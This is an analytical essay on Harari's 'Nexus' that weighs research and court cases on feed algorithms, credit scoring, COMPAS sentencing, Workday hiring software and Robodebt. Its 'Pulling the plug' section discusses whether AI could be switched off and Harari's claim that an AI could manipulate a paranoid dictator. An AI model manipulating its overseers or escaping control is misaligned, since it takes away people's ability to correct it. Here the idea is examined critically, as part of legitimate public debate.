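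Research on Twitter supports part of this. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm with those users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed users more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, which fits Harari's idea of a system that optimises for its target rather than for what its readers want.

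In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether such posts change people. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, they reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, using a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Some participants saw more of these posts and others fewer. Those who saw more felt colder towards the opposing party and those who saw fewer felt warmer, by a little over two points on a hundred-point scale.

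The other experiment tested X's own algorithm. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The algorithm also demoted posts from traditional news organisations, which is about the most direct evidence an experiment could provide that it displaces editors.

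But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. Harari blames the algorithms for much of the world's current "conspiracy theories, fake news and social disturbances", and neither experiment comes close to showing that. There is good evidence that ranking can shift opinions, but much weaker evidence that it has destabilised whole societies.

The comparison with Lenin also leaves out the platform's owner. Lenin chose *Iskra*'s editorial line, whereas a ranking algorithm works towards a target that a company sets and can change. The experiment on X cannot separate what the algorithm learned for itself from what the company's staff wanted it to promote. If the staff wanted the result, the power that editors lost went to the platform's owner, not to the algorithm.

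### Pulling the plug

Gardels asked Harari about the technology companies' assurance that they could always switch AI off. "Only on a very small scale," he replied. Someone could shut down a rogue program that was trying to launch missiles, he said, but he expects billions of AI bureaucrats in hospitals, schools and armies. If people discover after a few years that something has gone badly wrong, they can't close all the hospitals. He compared the assurance to coal and oil companies promising, a century ago, to switch off the Industrial Revolution if it turned out to pollute.

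People would keep AI running because they depended on it, as they do with the internet, so Harari's argument doesn't require AI to resist being shut down. That makes it stronger than stories about machines that stop people from switching them off. But it best explains why a total shutdown would be difficult, and hardly anyone would need one. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without shutting down industry, though this took decades and required substitutes. For a bank, the substitute for AI would be staff who still know how to assess a loan, so Harari's argument is much stronger for a bank that has let them all go.

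By October 2026 he had added a more general reason for doubt. He said in London that there is no known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one; chickens, for example, don't control humans. This is hard to reconcile with the Noema interview, where he said that nuclear physicists usually take orders from experts in theology or ideology. Those experts are in charge because they know how to unite people, regardless of who would score higher on an intelligence test.

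He could reply that AI will be better at that too. In the same interview he observed that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He thought an AI would find a paranoid dictator very easy to manipulate. The emperors support his argument better than the chickens do, because they were people who lost control from within, though many of the subordinates commanded legions.

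He also told the London audience that people are "still in control". He advised using existing AI in fields such as medicine and transport and not racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is hard to reconcile with his argument two years earlier that the danger came from limited systems doing routine work inside hospitals and banks.

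## Loans, jobs and prison sentences: who answers for the decision

Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know why, if only to find out whether the bank made a mistake. In chapter 9 of *Nexus*, Harari worries that with AI, nobody will be able to tell her. He admits that the old bureaucracies were opaque too, but a clerk had applied some rule, and a judge or a journalist could find the clerk and ask about it. A model that weighs a thousand details of a person's life may produce no reason that she could dispute, and its builders may not know one either. Harari has in mind algorithms that help decide loans, college admissions and prison sentences. He offers AlphaGo as a warning, because people struggled to explain how it chose its moves.

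Harari also sees an advantage in using so many details. People find it hard to weigh many considerations at once and tend to look for a single reason, so a banker may fix on one fact about an applicant, such as her race. A model that takes all those details into account could treat her more fairly, but its decision would be harder to check.

Harari proposes several remedies. Whoever collects data about a person should use it for her benefit, as a family doctor does. Nobody should pool it all in one place, even if that would be efficient, so the police and insurers should not share a database with the hospital. If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them back. The systems must leave people room to change rather than hold them forever to what their records predict. People should also have a right to explanation, a legal claim to be told how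 an automated system reached a decision about them. Since hardly anyone could audit a model alone, he wants institutions to do it for them, using human experts and computers together.

Most of these rules concern surveillance. Keeping databases apart, for example, won't help a refused borrower learn why she was turned down. For that, she depends almost entirely on the right to explanation and on the institutions that would enforce it.

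### A risk score in court

Harari's courtroom example is the case of Eric Loomis, which also opens Jeffries's *I, Algorithm*, a review of *Nexus* in Literary Review. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report officials prepared for the judge included a risk score from a program called COMPAS, which estimated how likely he was to reoffend.

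The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with people who have similar histories, and rates his risk from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

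Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and he could not check it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that he had seen his scores and could verify the 21 answers about his record that came with them, such as his twelve arrests. She held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that some studies have found signs of racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

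Loomis's case is a weaker example of a machine sentencing a man than it first seems. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged such a sentence. The judge also disbelieved Loomis about the shooting and counted the shooting against him, which Wisconsin law allowed. The judge's assurance deserves some suspicion, because he had cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation, but nobody can show that COMPAS lengthened the sentence.

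The secrecy in this case was also commercial, and Wisconsin could have avoided that part by refusing to buy a tool with a secret formula. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, cited research in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Anyone could follow a formula with four inputs. She complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

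In a later experiment in the same state, reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 cases in Dane County. The judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail in a randomly chosen share of them. The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without the assessment and about 76 per cent with it. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following the algorithm alone would have produced worse ones. This judge was clearly not just approving what the software recommended, though the study covered bail rather than sentencing, and only one county.

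### What a lender must explain

European law has gone further on loans. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. One applicant who was turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because it had only the number.

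In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows such decisions only on certain grounds, including explicit consent. Even then, the person must generally be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human step in. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee pass on a refusal that the score has in practice settled.

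In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court clarified what an applicant can find out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the check had used and how they had led to the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far the result would have changed with different data, for example that she would have passed without one late payment. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

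Legal scholars had doubted that this right existed. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding. The ruling also addresses part of Harari's worry. A borrower can learn, without understanding a thousand weights, that one late payment led to her rejection, and she can check whether she paid late.

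But an explanation of this sort can be true and still leave out the problem. A bank might correctly say that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that its model also marks down everyone in her neighbourhood. To discover that, someone has to compare many applicants, which is a job for the auditing institutions Harari wants rather than for her.

In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new credit score based on twelve criteria, with points that people can add up themselves. If a score like this works about as well as a more complicated one, then credit scoring did not have to be opaque, and keeping it that way was a choice.

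The EU's AI Act was meant to add protections, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in credit scoring, recruitment and courts. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The two credit rulings don't depend on the Act, because they interpret the older privacy law.

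### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday, a Californian firm. He says he got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software and that American discrimination law did not cover it.

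Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The law covers employers and their agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting candidates. (She meant a company that acts for another company, not an agent in Harari's sense.) At the hearing, she had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who don't know what the tool does haven't discriminated on purpose, and if the vendor isn't liable either, it seems nobody is. Seven months earlier, the European court had found much the same gap between SCHUFA and the lenders.

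Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reviewing résumés. But she would not hold a spreadsheet's maker liable if an employer used the program to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had meant to discriminate.

Under Lin's ruling, a software vendor can be liable for rejections. Whether Workday is liable remains undecided, because Lin judged only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would make a case. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants over forty join him in a collective age discrimination claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that in June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software can treat gaps in a work history as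 signs of disability. Workday called the claims false and said its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked Lin to break up the group. She will hear the request on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. In one that could badly damage the plaintiffs' case, Workday says they describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, quick and unexplained refusals are weak evidence that AI was involved.

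Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That may be a good defence, but it is a striking argument to be making more than three years into a lawsuit. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected using Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. The figure does not distinguish rejections by an algorithm from rejections by a recruiter on the same platform. Experts have told Reuters that such lawsuits may be rare because many applicants never learn that an employer used AI. A right to explanation does little for these applicants, because they don't know there is an automated decision to ask about.

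### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused more proven harm than COMPAS or Workday, and it used no AI. The flaw was in a division calculation, though Robyn Arianrhod, reviewing *Nexus* in Australian Book Review, cites the scheme as a case of flawed AI algorithms.

From 2015, the Australian government compared people's yearly incomes in tax office records with the incomes they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and earn nothing for the next 13, while she was on benefits. The scheme would divide her yearly income of A$26,000 by 26 and assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income.

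Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, paid a single person about A$529 a fortnight. In late 2016 she would have lost 50 cents for each dollar she earned between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore have cut her payment by A$75 plus A$447.60, or A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights, leaving aside smaller adjustments, the scheme would have billed her for about A$6,794 that she did not owe. The average also understated her earnings while she was working, but she drew no benefits then, so this did not reduce the bill.

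If she could not find her old payslips, the agency treated the average as correct. As in the Romanian citizenship review, officials left people to prove their case with papers that many no longer had.

Welfare lawyers quickly understood what was wrong with the calculation without needing a right to explanation, and people could appeal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned rather than contest them at a higher level, where the decisions would have been public. It kept averaging everyone else's income until late 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

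In 2021 a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of an earlier settlement.

People could still appeal their Robodebt debts, but the government had arranged matters so that an appeal could correct one person's debt without correcting the rule behind it. Harari uses the term "self-correcting mechanism" for a procedure by which an institution finds and repairs its own errors, and Robodebt is a good example of one failing. Because machine intelligence was not at fault, the case supports his account of bureaucracy better than his fear of unfathomable AI.

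Automation still mattered, because it allowed the error to be repeated much faster. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year, often by contacting employers, and the new system could start that many in a week. Harari's remedy of keeping databases separate would also have helped, because the scheme depended on joining tax records to welfare records. But a government that never compared them would find it hard to catch real fraud.

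### Profit, and the people whom AI would replace

In his Guardian review of *Nexus*, Killian Fox objected that Harari says little about capitalism. The cases on loans, jobs and sentencing support his objection. Northpointe and SCHUFA kept their formulas secret for commercial reasons, and Workday's main defence is that it is a vendor whose customers make the decisions. The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari’s latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* similarly blames decisions by the people running companies for harms that Harari attributes to algorithms. Harari could point to Robodebt, where a government with no shareholders did worse than any of these firms, though it too was trying to save money.

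Manik Konch's 2025 review of *Nexus* in *AI & Society* is more favourable. Konch praises the book's sweep and presents it as building up to a critique of "algorithmic governance", meaning rule by automated decisions. The term fairly describes Robodebt, which did govern people, though its algorithm was trivial.

Harari concedes that AI may be fairer and more efficient than human officials. This is harder to reconcile with his argument, because there is good evidence for it. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Bradley similarly observed that officials had often relied on a judge's intuition for questions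 such as how long to supervise an offender.

Judges don't always improve on the software, either. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other ten per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. In the Dane County experiment, by contrast, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The tools and the courts differed, so requiring that a human always have the last word would help in some courts and do harm in others.

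People aren't very good at explaining their decisions, either. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for being Black will rarely say so, and may not know it, so researchers needed tens of thousands of invented applications to measure the bias. An auditor can give a model the same application twice, changing only the name, and compare the scores in a few seconds, if the company that owns the model allows it.
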